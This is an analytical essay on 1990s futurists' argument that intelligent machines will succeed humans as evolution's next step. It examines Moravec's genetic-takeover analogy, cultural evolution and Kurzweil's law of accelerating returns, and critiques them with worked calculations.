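# Machine succession as the next step of evolution in the futurism of the 1990s

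## The argument that machines are evolution's next step

Machine succession is the replacement of humans by intelligent machines as the leading form of life or mind on Earth. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler warned that "the machines are gaining ground upon us". Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quoted this line when the idea had come back into fashion. Between 1988 and 2000, several roboticists, inventors and science writers predicted what Butler had feared. They drew on the theory of evolution to argue that intelligent machines would follow humans much as humans had followed earlier animals.

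The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He used the name Singularity for the point at which such minds would drive events and older models of the future would fail. Kevin Kelly, then an editor of *Wired*, wrote in *Out of Control* (1994) that machines and institutions were growing more like living things. George Dyson (1997), a historian of technology, anticipated in *Darwin Among the Machines* that a new intelligence would arise unplanned in computer networks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Hugo de Garis (1989), a builder of artificial neural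 networks, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that twenty-first-century politics would center on which species, human or machine, was to be dominant. Not all of these writers welcomed what they foresaw, and Vinge thought it might kill everyone.

### Natural selection

Darwin used natural selection to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings. Individuals of a species differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some differences help individuals leave more offspring. Hares with thick coats survive cold winters more often than hares with thin ones, so thick coats become more common with each generation. Selection favors only what helps under current conditions, so if the climate warms, coats will become thinner again. Earlier writers had proposed that species change, but they had no mechanism to explain it, as the computer scientist Christopher Langton (1996)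 pointed out in *A Dynamical Pattern*.

The futurists could apply the theory to machines because none of these conditions requires flesh or genes. Selection needs only a replicator, meaning anything that gets copied, with variations that affect how often it gets copied again. Dyson recounted an early test of this idea. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to set up a closed ring of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. He drew the first numbers from a shuffled pack of cards. Under his rules, a number could reproduce only when certain different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, clusters of numbers formed that copied themselves, and some repaired themselves when digits were removed at random.

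Parasites also appeared in the first runs. These were single numbers that reproduced faster than the elaborate clusters, overran them and stopped evolution until Barricelli changed the rules so that a parasite could reproduce only once per generation. An experiment on a ring of 512 cells shows little about life on Earth, but it supports the futurists' premise that selection can work on things other than organisms. It also gives some reason for caution about where selection leads, since selection there favoured the simplest thing that could be copied, and the more complex clusters persisted only after Barricelli intervened.

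### Trends and progress

Much of the dispute depends on the meanings of "trend" and "progress". A trend is a lasting rise or fall in a measured quantity. Progress is a trend that someone judges to be an improvement.

Body size illustrates the difference between a trend and progress. The nineteenth-century fossil hunter Edward Drinker Cope noticed that mammals and dinosaurs tended to grow larger over time. Kelly reported in *Out of Control* that later palaeontologists found this pattern in about two-thirds of the recorded cases. Anyone with enough dated bones can check for such a trend by measuring them. Calling the trend progress adds the claim that large animals are better than small ones, which measurement can't settle. Large animals have less to fear from predators but more trouble finding enough to eat.

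The biologist Daniel McShea, in *Evolutionary Success* (2023), recommended the neutral word "trend" and suspected that people who speak of evolutionary "progress" mean to put a positive spin on certain trends. The philosopher Timothy Shanahan, in the Encyclopedia of the Life Sciences' *Progress* (2001), likewise held that progress requires improvement as well as direction, and said both are hard to define.

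The idea that the history of life shows progress came from outside biology. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* traces it to Christian teaching about the last things. Secular thinkers turned this teaching into a belief that human history advances, then extended the belief to the history of life, reasoning that life had led to humans. Nineteenth-century writers usually identified the highest stage with people in their own part of the world. For Karl Marx this was the European working class, and for the philosopher Herbert Spencer it was the British. In 1862 Spencer defined evolution as a change from "indefinite, incoherent homogeneity" to "definite, coherent heterogeneity", or from sameness to organised variety. This definition describes a trend, but Spencer also considered the change an advance, in societies as well as in bodies.

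In the twentieth century, the British zoologist Julian Huxley, who was the first director-general of UNESCO, championed the idea of evolutionary progress within biology. He thought the most important fact about evolution was that natural selection leads to improvement. His influence reached even the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who later became the best-known opponent of evolutionary progress. In 1970 Gould wrote that the history of most major groups was one of mechanical improvement, a view he dropped later that decade.

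By the 1990s many biologists had come to doubt evolutionary progressivism, the view that later stages of evolution are better or higher than earlier ones. Some avoided even the neutral claim that evolution has a direction. When Kelly looked through textbooks on evolution for *Out of Control*, he could not find one with "trends" or "direction" in its index. Indexes are weak evidence about the fossil record, but they give some indication of what biologists then cared to teach. In 2001 Shanahan reported that biologists still had no consensus on the matter. The futurists were therefore relying on a view of evolution that had lost much of its standing among specialists, and several futurists knew this.

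### The argument in five claims

The futurists did not set their case out in steps. Assembled from their separate books and essays, it comes to five claims:

1. Evolution runs toward intelligence.
2. Culture is a further evolution, and it outruns genes.
3. Machines will carry that evolution on without humans.
4. No one can stop this.
5. People should therefore welcome it.

Claim 2 relies on the concept of cultural evolution, which is change in the ideas, skills and artefacts that people pass on by learning rather than through genes. Claim 4, the inevitability claim, is that machine succession will happen whatever people decide. If it is true, there is little room for steering, meaning deliberate action to change whether, when or in what form the succession happens.

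Few of the authors held all five claims. In the table, "in part" means that the author accepted the claim with a serious reservation, and a dash means that the author's case did not depend on it.

| Author | 1. Toward intelligence | 2. Culture outruns genes | 3. Machines without humans | 4. No one can stop it | 5. Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | In part | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
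| Vinge | – | In part | In part | Yes | No |
| Kelly | No | Yes | In part | In part | In part |
| Dyson | In part | In part | In part | In part | Undecided |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| de Garis | In part | – | Yes | No | Yes, with dread |

Moravec makes claims 2 and 3 most clearly. He held that printing and later inventions had sped up cultural evolution, and that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture would then no longer need human bodies, an outcome that Moravec (1989), in *Human Culture*, called a genetic takeover. He welcomed this outcome: in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) offered "a worthy successor" as one way to describe what humanity would have produced, and in *Robot* (1999) he called intelligent machines "children of our minds".

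His support for claim 1 is less clear. In *The Age of Robots* he classed robots by comparison with animals, expecting reptile-class robots from 2000, mammal-class from 2010, primate-class from 2020 and human-class from 2030. Although this sequence looks like the old ladder of life with machines added at the top, Moravec also described natural selection as blind to the future, and he used the sequence more as a timetable for engineers than as a law of biology.

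Moravec took conflicting positions on claim 4. In *Mind Children* he described a tide of cultural change sweeping humanity away, but he also wrote that people have gained "partial sight" and can choose to guide evolution's hand. Five years later he was working out how human voters might tax robot companies to pay for everyone's retirement, write laws into the machines' characters and keep the most powerful minds off the Earth. Such plans make sense only if people can influence the outcome.

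Vinge accepted claim 4 and rejected claim 5. He argued that the Singularity would happen if it could, because every advance in automation brings so large an advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought the result could be "pretty bad" and named human extinction as one possibility. He conceded that the Singularity might never come if computers turned out to lack anything like the power of a brain. He also thought people could still set the initial conditions, though he doubted that they would know how to set them well. In his view, the superhuman minds might be humans closely joined to computers rather than machines alone.

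Vinge's argument relies on evolution much less than Moravec's does. He used it as an analogy for speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such trials faster still.

Kelly denied claim 1. In *Out of Control* he first granted that evolution shows no progress, then proposed seven trends: irreversibility, complexity, diversity, numbers of individuals, specialisation, dependence on other living things, and the capacity to evolve. Intelligence is not on the list. He did accept claim 2, writing that cultural evolution "took over" once intelligence had appeared, but he did not predict that machines would replace humans. Artificial evolution, he wrote in the same book, would stay outside humans' "exclusive control", and people would have to give up some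 command over machines to benefit from them. The "global mind" he described in a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions is made of human brains as well as telephones. Kelly was content with where all this led because possibilities would grow, and he did not ask his readers to welcome their own disappearance.

Dyson's position is the hardest to classify. In the best-known line of *Darwin Among the Machines*, he writes that he is "firmly on the side of nature" but suspects that nature is on the side of the machines. He thought all intelligence was collective and counted people as part of the new one, telling Salon that the Net would not run for a minute without the people at their desks. He also thought that individual humans might grow duller inside it, because evolution discards what is no longer needed. This fits poorly with a simple reading of claim 1, since a process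 that builds intelligence in one place can remove it in another. Asked about the outcome, Dyson said that whether it was good or bad "completely depends on how you look at it".

Kurzweil came closest to holding all five claims. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* sets out his claim that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially. He had a reservation about claim 3 because he expected humans to merge with their machines rather than be left behind by them.

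De Garis reversed Vinge's position. He favoured building advanced machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects, but believed that people could prevent it and might fight a war over it. In 1989 he called for a world conference on whether to build them, which would be pointless if no one could stop it. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to create "the next rung up the ladder of dominant species", and Terrans, who refuse to risk extermination. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that Moravec expected a period of calm after the machines left for space, while de Garis expected the Terrans to go after them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hugo de Garis*, he argued for both sides and came down as a Cosmist.

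### Where the claims come apart

These disagreements are possible because each claim can be true while the next is false. Evolution could run toward intelligence through genes alone, with brains growing over millions of years and no culture quick enough to overtake genes. Even if culture does outrun genes, it may still need people to carry it. Moravec conceded in 1988 that it did, writing that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings".

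Claim 4 is stronger than claim 3 because it replaces "will" with "must". Machines might take over because people chose to build them or failed to object, when a different choice would have prevented it. Vinge's essay shows that a person can accept claim 4 without accepting claim 5, since someone can be certain that something is coming and dread it.

The claims also depend on each other less than the numbering suggests. Vinge based claim 4 on competition between people and assumed nothing about where evolution is heading, so refuting claim 1 would not affect his argument. Moravec's welcome of machine succession would also partly survive. According to the publisher's account of *Robot*, we will want the machines to outdistance us because they are our children. That is a judgement about what people ought to care about, and it needs its own defence regardless of where evolution is heading.

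## The view that culture is a second evolution that will outgrow genes

Moravec borrowed the idea of a genetic takeover from a theory about the origin of life by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith of the University of Glasgow. He applied it to culture in September 1987, at a workshop that Langton organised in Los Alamos, New Mexico, on artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. Cairns-Smith and the biologist Richard Dawkins also spoke there, according to Yaeger's *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987). Moravec published his talk in 1989 as "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway", and he drew the same parallel in the opening pages of *Mind Children* (1988).

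### From clay to nucleic acids

Organisms today inherit their characteristics through DNA. Cells use proteins to copy DNA, and they build those proteins from instructions in the DNA. It is hard to see how such a system could start from nothing, so Cairns-Smith proposed that life began with something simpler, clay. According to *Genetic Takeover*, an online summary of his book of that name, clay crystals grow layer by layer, and the pattern of defects in one layer carries over into the next. When a crystal breaks, the fragments keep growing with the same pattern.

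Cairns-Smith thought that these patterns could evolve. Different defects would speed up different chemical reactions on the crystal's surface. If one pattern produced a protective organic coating, crystals with that pattern would last longer and leave more fragments. Over time the clays would make more complicated organic molecules, until some could copy themselves and became the forerunners of DNA. For a while organisms would have had both mineral and organic genes. Eventually the organic genes would have directed all of their own production, and the mineral genes would have disappeared.

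The organic genes only had to take over the clay's jobs one after another, without ever reading the information in the clay. An essay also called *Genetic Takeover*, on the website The Origin of Life, explains that this could happen gradually because the first organisms could live without the organic molecules, so the molecules could vary without killing the organisms. The essay compares the clay to a booster rocket, which a spacecraft needs to leave the atmosphere and then discards.

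Biologists remain unconvinced that any of this happened. Tyler, in *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, collected comments on the theory from popular science books. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected it because no one had convincingly shown heredity in clay, and because even evolving clay might never have become complex enough to support nucleic acids. The physicist Paul Davies also saw very little experimental evidence for it, though he thought the principle of genetic takeover was sound. Moravec's precedent is therefore a hypothesis. Many biologists believe, on better evidence, that RNA, also a nucleic acid, carried hereditary information before DNA did. That case supports Moravec's argument less well, because RNA is still essential to every living cell.

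### From genes to machines

Moravec saw a similar sequence in human history. Genes directed the growth of brains, and people with those brains could learn from one another. What they learned became a second inheritance, which helped them find food and raise children, much as the organic coating had helped the clay. Later they moved more of this inheritance into libraries and then computers. Moravec expected machines to do a larger share of maintaining it every year, until they no longer needed human help. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", and culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

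Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, listed the inventions that had let people keep up with a growing culture, including the division of labour, schooling, poetry as an aid to memory, written records, and machines that do some of our thinking. Each moved some essential activity out of the individual body or brain. He also held that culture is already by far the larger part of us, measured as information.

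A rough count supports him on that point. The human genome is about three billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so each takes two bits to record. That comes to about 750 megabytes, or the plain text of some 750 long books, and a modest public library holds more. But the count does not capture how culture depends on genes. A library has no effect until someone reads it, and readers develop from their genomes.

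Moravec conceded that culture still needed people, so his case depends on the last step, at which machines can do without them. The trend he described does not establish that step, because the share of work that machines do could rise from 50% to 99% and culture would still need people if the remaining 1% was indispensable. Moravec expected the last step because of a forecast about engineering. Yaeger noted that in the 1987 talk Moravec predicted computers would reach human-level intelligence within 20 to 50 years, between 2007 and 2037, depending on whether they were supercomputers or personal computers.

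### Memes and the inheritance of improvements

Dawkins had given the futurists a way to treat culture as evolving in its own right. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he proposed the meme, a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. On this view memes are replicators, like genes. A catchy tune spreads because people remember it and hum it, whether or not humming helps them to have children. Some practices, such as contraception, have spread even though they reduce the number of children people have.

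This gives culture its own standard of success, without which it would make little sense to call culture and genes competitors. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), in a passage that Tyler reproduces, Dawkins himself called cultural evolution "many orders of magnitude faster" than evolution based on DNA, and thought it conceivable that a new takeover, led by computers, would leave DNA far behind. The essay on The Origin of Life tentatively credits Moravec with first suggesting a modern takeover, but Dawkins's book appeared a year before Moravec's talk.

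In *Artificial Life*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) compared two kinds of inheritance to explain why artificial organisms might change faster still. In Darwin's kind, a giraffe that stretches its neck does not pass on the extra length. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had believed that it did. He was wrong about giraffes, but Farmer and Belin thought his account was essentially right for culture, a contrast that Gould also drew. A potter who finds a better glaze can teach it to an apprentice the next day.

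Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to extend this kind of inheritance from ideas to bodies. A car's blueprint already works somewhat like a genome, because when engineers improve it, every later car has the improvement. The designs of artificial organisms would be stored in a form that computers could read and change. At first people would change them for commercial reasons. As the organisms became more intelligent, they would change their own designs. In Farmer and Belin's version of the giraffe example, the giraffe decides that its offspring would benefit from longer necks and genetically engineers them.

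Farmer and Belin differed from Moravec on the future of DNA. They counted genetically engineered organisms as artificial life, and expected that people might one day redesign their children. Genes would then survive, edited by culture. The result could be a very different kind of human, but not a genetic takeover, because DNA would still carry the information.

Farmer and Belin also described what was then known about machines that reproduce. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann had sketched a machine that would build a copy of itself from spare parts, following a description it carried. A NASA study group had considered robot mines on the Moon that would dig up aluminium and make more of themselves, and concluded that 100 metric tons of material would be enough to start. No one had built either. Computer viruses did copy themselves, but Farmer and Belin conceded that they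 evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them, since a random change to a virus almost always broke it. They still expected artificial organisms to emerge within fifty to a hundred years, for economic reasons, and urged people to shape them.

### How much faster culture changes

The difference in speed can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that a population contains two versions of a gene and that one version has a constant advantage. Its progress is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of copies of the favoured version for each copy of the other. When 0.1% of the copies are of the favoured version, the odds are 1 to 999. When 99.9% are, the odds are 999 to 1. The odds must therefore grow by a factor of 999 × 999, or about a million. If they grow at a steady rate, the time this takes is

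time = ln(999 × 999) ÷ rate ≈ 13.8 ÷ rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. A gene with a 1% advantage has a rate of about 0.01 per generation, so it needs about 1,380 generations. At 25 years to a generation, that is some 34,500 years.

The same formula can describe how one practice, such as a new way of storing grain, replaces another. If the odds that a person uses the new practice grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, the share of people using it rises from 0.1% to 99.9% in about 28 years. In this example, the practice spreads about 1,250 times as fast as the gene.

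That figure combines two differences. People can take up a practice in any year of their lives but inherit genes only once, which accounts for a factor of 25. The remaining factor of 50 comes from assuming that the practice gains 0.5 per year while the gene gains 0.01 per generation. Some practices have much weaker advantages than this, and some genes have much stronger ones. At 0.01 a year, the practice would take about 1,380 years, which is still only a twenty-fifth of the time the gene would take.

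Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, who study cultural evolution at the University of Maine, give another reason culture changes quickly. According to *UMaine researchers* (2021), a university press release about their work, people inherit genes from only two parents but can learn from any number of peers and experts. A useful practice can therefore spread between people of the same age. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, illustrated the speed of cultural change by comparing a village with Manhattan and a stone axe with a microchip. Culture had produced the city and the chip too fast for human biology to keep up.

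So the futurists were right that culture can change much faster than genes, but changing faster than genes is not the same as replacing them. The calculation compares one version of a gene with another, and one practice with another. It doesn't model competition between practices and genes. Bacteria can go through several generations in a day and evolve far faster than elephants, but they have not replaced elephants. A practice that spreads to nearly everyone in 28 years can also vanish in another 28.

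The speed of culture can even be read as evidence that culture is useful to genes. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, two founders of the modern study of cultural evolution, argued that the human capacity for culture is a product of natural selection. In a passage that *Trust and Cooperation* quotes, they wrote that "culture would never have evolved unless it could do things that genes can't". People who could learn new ways of getting food when the climate changed would have survived more often than people who had to wait for their genes to change. If so, genes for cultural learning spread because culture changes faster than genes do. Culture could still take over later, since Cairns-Smith's organic molecules also spread at first because they helped the clay, but this argument gives no reason to expect a takeover.

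### Whether culture copies itself

In Cairns-Smith's story, two materials both carry copies of information, and Moravec's parallel works best if culture does the same. Genes are copied very accurately, and human parents pass on an error in roughly one DNA letter in a hundred million. People who learn from others often misremember or only partly understand what they saw, and they mix what they learn from several people. A cook who knows two recipes for the same soup may make something in between.

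Mixing of this kind can stop selection from working. Suppose that each learner picks two people at random and takes the average of what they do. The variance between people then halves with every round of learning. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the original variance is left, and selection has almost no differences to act on. Selection on culture can continue only to the extent that people keep inventing new variants or copy one person at a time.

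People also redesign what they copy. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives forks and paper clips as examples of objects that went through several poorer versions before one design became dominant. Users and makers could see what was wrong with a fork and try to correct it. Deliberate correction is quicker than waiting for a lucky accident, but it makes the direction of change depend partly on what people want.

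Other practices survive because people do not redesign them. Many people in the tropics eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, and cooks make it safe by long soaking and toasting. A small remaining dose can harm people over the years without affecting the taste, so a cook who shortened the process to save work would notice nothing wrong. The tradition protects people only if cooks copy it faithfully, so culture here resembles genes much more than it does in the case of the fork.

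Dawkins himself recognised that memes seem to blend and to change in copying, and researchers still disagree about how close the analogy with genes is. Gessler (2002), in *Computer Models of Cultural Evolution*, judged that an adequate theory "remains elusive" despite several bold attempts. Agreement had grown by 2023, when Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reported in *Machine culture* that researchers generally accept that culture has variation, transmission and selection, but still argue about how far the comparison with genes holds.

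Moravec's forecast does not depend on memes in the strict sense. It requires culture to accumulate and machines to carry it, and computers copy files far more exactly than people copy one another. Without memes, though, he loses part of his explanation. He wrote that human DNA would have lost an "evolutionary race", which suggests that culture competes with genes for its own continuation. If culture changes largely because people redesign it, then machines would take over because people had built them and given them more and more work, and the theory of replicators would add little to the explanation.

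### How genes and culture shape each other

According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, Boyd and Richerson accepted in papers of 1976 and 1978 that selection acts on both genes and culture, but argued that it was too early to conclude that the two were in conflict. They built simple mathematical models of how each affects the other. The field that grew from this work studies gene–culture coevolution, in which a change in culture alters which genes do well, and the resulting genetic change alters which practices do well.

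The best-known example is milk. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy because they stop making the enzyme lactase. Where people herded cattle and drank their milk, adults who kept making lactase got more food from each animal, and the gene variants responsible spread. As more adults could digest milk, dairying became more worthwhile. Herding may have spread faster than the genes did, but genes still mattered, because herding changed which variants natural selection favored.

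The US National Academies' volume *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) describes similar cases. Populations that ate starchy food evolved extra copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. As populations grew and epidemic diseases spread, variants that protect against malaria became common, including the one that causes sickle-cell disease. Scans of human DNA suggest that many more genes changed in response to farming, although the effects of most of these variants were still unknown in 2010. Kasser, Lala and colleagues noted in *Not by selection alone* that many people think the evidence for gene–culture coevolution is limited to a few cases such as lactase, and blamed this impression on confusion about what the theory covers.

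The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash", meaning that human biology limits the forms culture can take. *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* quotes this remark. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead emphasized culture's influence on genes. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* quotes a passage in which he called cultural evolution the "central force" in human genetic evolution for hundreds of thousands of years or longer.

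Even Henrich's view falls short of a takeover, because in it culture strongly influences genes but does not replace them. People need culture to survive, and so far culture has needed people. That mutual dependence could still end. Cairns-Smith's theory also includes a period in which clay and organic genes worked together, and Moravec would say that humans are in such a period now. But gene–culture coevolution removes one reason for believing him, since the record shows culture changing human genes but no sign that it is starting to replace them.

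### Whether culture has overtaken genes

Recent work further supports the idea that humans now adapt mostly through culture. Waring and Wood (2025) argue in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* that the main form of human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture. According to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, their central idea is that culture "preempts" genetic adaptation. Natural selection once acted against poor eyesight because it reduced a person's chances of surviving. Glasses now correct the problem within a day, which weakens that selection. Caesarean sections also weaken selection by making it possible to survive births that would once have killed the mother or the child.

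These examples support Moravec's claim that culture has been taking over functions that once belonged to biology. They also show that culture can keep changing genes in ways that make people more dependent on it, which he passed over. If glasses protect people with poor eyesight from selection, gene variants for poor eyesight can become more common, and later generations will need glasses more.

Waring and Wood do not expect machines to succeed humans. The systems they describe are hospitals, schools and governments, which consist largely of people. Waring and Wood argue that culture solves problems mainly for groups, and that humans are therefore becoming more dependent on their societies. They compare this change to the evolution of many-celled bodies from single cells. In the far future, societies might evolve mostly through culture and use genetic engineering to control their members'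 DNA, but the members would still be our biological descendants.

Their theory is based on a review of existing evidence and has not been tested directly. They have proposed a way to measure how fast the shift is happening and plan to collect data over a long period. They also warn against treating cultural evolution as progress or as inevitable, so the futurists could not use their work to support either claim.

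### Machines as carriers of culture

Brinkmann and colleagues come closer to Moravec's subject. They define machine culture as culture that machines transmit or generate, and argue that intelligent machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution. Programs that produce text, images and game strategies add new variants. Chatbots pass on what people have written, and recommendation systems influence which variants people see and choose.

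Their clearest example was the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with moves that few humans would have made. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without records of human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people had developed over centuries, and went beyond them. An analysis of professional games found that the quality of human decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly. Players copied some of the program's moves and began to find moves that neither humans nor the program had played before.

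This is good evidence that machines can add to a human tradition without starting from it, but weaker evidence that culture can continue without people. Engineers built AlphaGo Zero and gave it a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and its discoveries entered the culture of Go because human players studied them.

Machine inventions do not always last once they reach people. Brinkmann and other researchers ran an experiment in which people learned solutions to a problem from one another and from an AI system. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* reports that some participants imitated a better but unintuitive solution from the AI, yet later participants did not adopt it. One experiment cannot show how often this happens, and the Go players evidently kept what they had learned. Still, the experiment suggests that human learning habits filter what machines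 contribute, at least where the learners are people.

Brinkmann and colleagues expected future culture to be a hybrid, made by humans and machines together. If machines learn mostly from other machines, repeated training can narrow their output to a few common forms, an effect known as model collapse. Brinkmann and colleagues thought human contributions might be crucial to preventing this, but that machines could probably also find ways to preserve variety without human help.

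In that case machines could generate, transmit and select culture by themselves, which would meet part of Moravec's condition for a takeover. They would also have to make more machines, which means running mines, power stations and chip factories. In 2023 Brinkmann and colleagues found that people still did much of the selecting, by rating machines' answers, choosing their training data and deciding which products to buy.

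## The view that evolution accelerates toward intelligence

Kurzweil saw the move from genes to culture as one speed-up in a much longer series. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that living things, human tools and intelligent machines belong to a single process that has been accelerating since the first cells. In his view, machines will become the main driver of evolution for the same reason that culture once replaced genes in that role, and anyone with the right data can estimate when this will happen by extending a curve.

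### The law of accelerating returns

The law starts from feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces something that speeds up the next. Kurzweil's main early example is DNA, which gave cells a protected record of their designs, so new designs could evolve without the loss of what already worked. Once the basic plans of animal bodies were set during the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, organs such as the brain could develop quickly. Computers show the same feedback more plainly. Engineers drew the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and now they design each generation on the machines of the previous one.

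In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) gave his fullest account of what grows in this process. He called it "order" and defined it as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for living things or making money for a program that picks shares. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds information but no order. A new scientific theory can have more order than the theories it replaces while being simpler. Order therefore differs from complexity, although Kurzweil thought that the two usually rise together.

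This definition makes the law hard to test on living things. Investors can rank share-picking programs by profit, but there is no comparable way to rank species by survival. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. A better fit to survival doesn't require more intelligence either, and in Barricelli's first runs the best copier was a single number. Kurzweil introduced intelligence through a historical sequence from cells and DNA to brains, then to technology, and soon to a mixture of human and machine thinking. That sequence follows only one line of descent, and the definition of order doesn't require it.

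He considered technology a continuation of biological evolution because people use each generation of tools to make the next and record what they have done. Other animals make tools, but he thought they do not build on them in this way.

Kurzweil accepted that progress in any particular method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. As a method nears its limit, engineers and investors put more effort into finding a replacement. In the 1950s manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil thought a long series of these curves adds up to exponential growth.

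### The price of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from 49 well-known calculators and computers built over the twentieth century. For each machine, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

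He attributed the upward curve to a second kind of feedback, in which people spent more on improving computers as the machines became cheaper and more useful. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, contrasted the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that earned more than a trillion dollars a year by the time the book appeared.

Part of this trend was already famous as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, regarded Moore's law as just "a set of industry expectations and goals", meaning that chips improved on schedule because every manufacturer planned to meet it. Kurzweil had a good answer to this, because his trend began with mechanical calculators and ran through electrical relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors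 before it reached chips. It was already under way in 1910, when manufacturers could not have been planning around Moore's law.

It is much less clear whether the rest of technology behaves like computing. The *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objected that Kurzweil had picked examples that fit his law and left out the many technologies that break it. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Nor is it obvious that anyone born later has seen more change than someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. That person saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by about 80% over the same period.

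### How much progress a century holds

Kurzweil also put a figure on progress in general. He held that its rate doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and its first 25 years would bring a century's worth. If the rate starts at one year of progress per year and doubles steadily every ten years, the total over T years is

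progress = (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

For 100 years this gives 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress. For 25 years it gives about 67.

Steady doubling therefore gives totals below both of Kurzweil's figures. The totals are higher if the growth rate itself rises, as he said it does, or if one credits every decade with the speed it reaches only at its end. With end-of-decade speeds, the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the next five years as 40, for a total of exactly 100, and the whole century counts as 20,460. Either way, his claim that the twenty-first century would see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth holds, because ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024.

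Small differences like this matter more when people extend the series. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* continues the halving until each step takes only hours. The steps 14, 7, 3.5 and so on never add up to more than 28 years, so progress would become infinite before 2030. Steady doubling instead gives steps of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so they imply no final date.

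These calculations all assume that progress can be measured in units. In computing, the unit is instructions per second per dollar. For technology as a whole, Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, but this count depends on a judgment about which changes qualify.

### The countdown chart

*The Singularity Is Near* contains a chart of such changes, called "Countdown to Singularity", that runs from the first life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on scales where each step multiplies by ten. The gap shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution has accelerated continually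 and that technology continued smoothly from biology.

A list can produce that line without any acceleration in the world. Suppose that a historian lists three events, which happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap after the first is 900 years and the gap after the second is 90, so from one point to the next both the age and the gap fall by one step. Adding an event from last year gives a gap of nine years after the third, and another point on the same line. More generally, if each event is r times as old as the one after it, then

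gap = age × (1 − 1/r)

and the gap is always the same share of the age. The historian has drawn a perfect line simply by choosing one event for each power of ten.

Real lists are less regular than this, but they don't need to be regular to fall near the diagonal. The next event on a list has to fall between the last one and the present, so a gap can never be longer than the age of the event before it. If the gap is at least a tenth of that age, the point lies within one step of the diagonal, on a chart that covers about nine steps. A list with one event per century would give a level line instead. The chart therefore shows that the entries on Kurzweil's list crowd toward the present, but it doesn't show whether important events do too or whether people divide recent history more finely.

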